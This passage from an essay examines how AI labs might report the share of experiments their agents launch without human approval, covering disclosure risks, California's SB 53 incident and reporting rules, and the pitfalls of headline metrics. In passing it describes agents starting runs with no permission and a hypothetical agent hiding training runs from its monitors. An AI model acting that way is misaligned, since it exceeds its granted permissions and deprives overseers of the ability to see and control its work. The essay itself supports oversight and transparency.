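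The November table contains none of this. It gives GPU-hours only as percentages and identifies no model or person. However, readers can sometimes work out a total by combining separate figures. If the laboratory in the invented week had disclosed that ten approved runs of 500 GPU-hours each made up half of its computing, anyone could have calculated its total of 10,000 GPU-hours. It is safer to give the size of the largest approval as a percentage too. A company that considers even the number of runs sensitive can set its first month at 100 and express later months relative to it, although readers then cannot work out how many launches each person approved.

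The objection is weaker for the number of launch groups. Anthropic has already published how many agents it runs at once and how many decisions they make in a month, and OpenAI has published how many tokens its median researcher uses each day. A competitor would learn little more from the number of launch groups. The standing rules are harder to publish. Outsiders need to know the rules' limits to judge the figure, but a rule such as "evaluations of the new 10-trillion-parameter model" would reveal a product. The company could publish the kind of work each rule covers and its size limit, and show the full text to the reviewer.

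### Legal duties that come close

No law in California, New York or the European Union requires a company to count its agents' unapproved experiments. The closest requirement is in California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Their safety frameworks must cover the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight mechanisms.

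These developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A company could include its unapproved share there if it thought unsupervised launches added to the risk, but the law doesn't require this. The public would not see the number, because the summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

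SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that hid a series of training runs from its monitors might qualify. The 12 groups without approval in the November table would not qualify if the agents had only used permissions that nobody had thought to limit. OpenAI has said it will regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, which could include both kinds of launch.

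Two other provisions of SB 53 would matter once a company had chosen to publish a share. The first forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that cited its share as evidence of safe internal use could therefore have to defend it. A court would have to settle whether "0.5 per cent unapproved" is misleading when one standing rule covers most of the launches, and published definitions would help the company's case. The second lets a developer redact the documents the law requires, for example to protect trade secrets. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The same rule would work well for a voluntary table of launches.

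The EU's AI Act is less relevant because it does not apply to research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they reach the market, which is when most of these experiments take place.

### Whether to publish one headline number

There are good reasons not to publish a single percentage. A comment on Redwood Research's blog calls the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure, because a company that has AI does different work than it would without it. Similarly, agents make small evaluations so easy to run that a laboratory runs many that no researcher would have bothered with. Without the 340 groups of evaluations in the November table, the unapproved share would be 64 per cent instead of 88, although people would have read the same plans.

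Headline numbers are also soon repeated without their notes. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday in its research organisation, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this doesn't mean 3.1 times as much scientific output. News reports of Anthropic's index disagree about where it started, with Mint giving below 1 per cent in February and Soni giving 1 per cent in March. If reports differ on a date, they are unlikely to preserve a note about standing rules. A single number is also easy to game, and the easiest way to lower it may be to have researchers click through hundreds of prompts.

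But if a company publishes only a table, someone else will calculate a headline figure from it. A critic would choose the 88 per cent and the company's press office the 2.4 per cent, and both would be right under their own definitions. It is better to define the headline figure before anyone knows which number the definition will produce. The commenter's objection is also stronger against claims about how much AI speeds up research than against a count of sign-offs, because someone who wants to know how many experiments start without a person having seen them would want to include the extra evaluations.

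The objection is right that a percentage can rise either because people read fewer plans or because agents launch more experiments. Counts distinguish these causes. For November, the laboratory could lead with this sentence: "Our agents started 500 groups of experiments, of which people approved 50 individually or from a list, 430 ran under nine standing permissions, 12 had no permission, and 8 have no readable record." A newspaper could print it whole, and readers who disagree about whether standing permissions count as sign-off can each calculate their own percentage from it.
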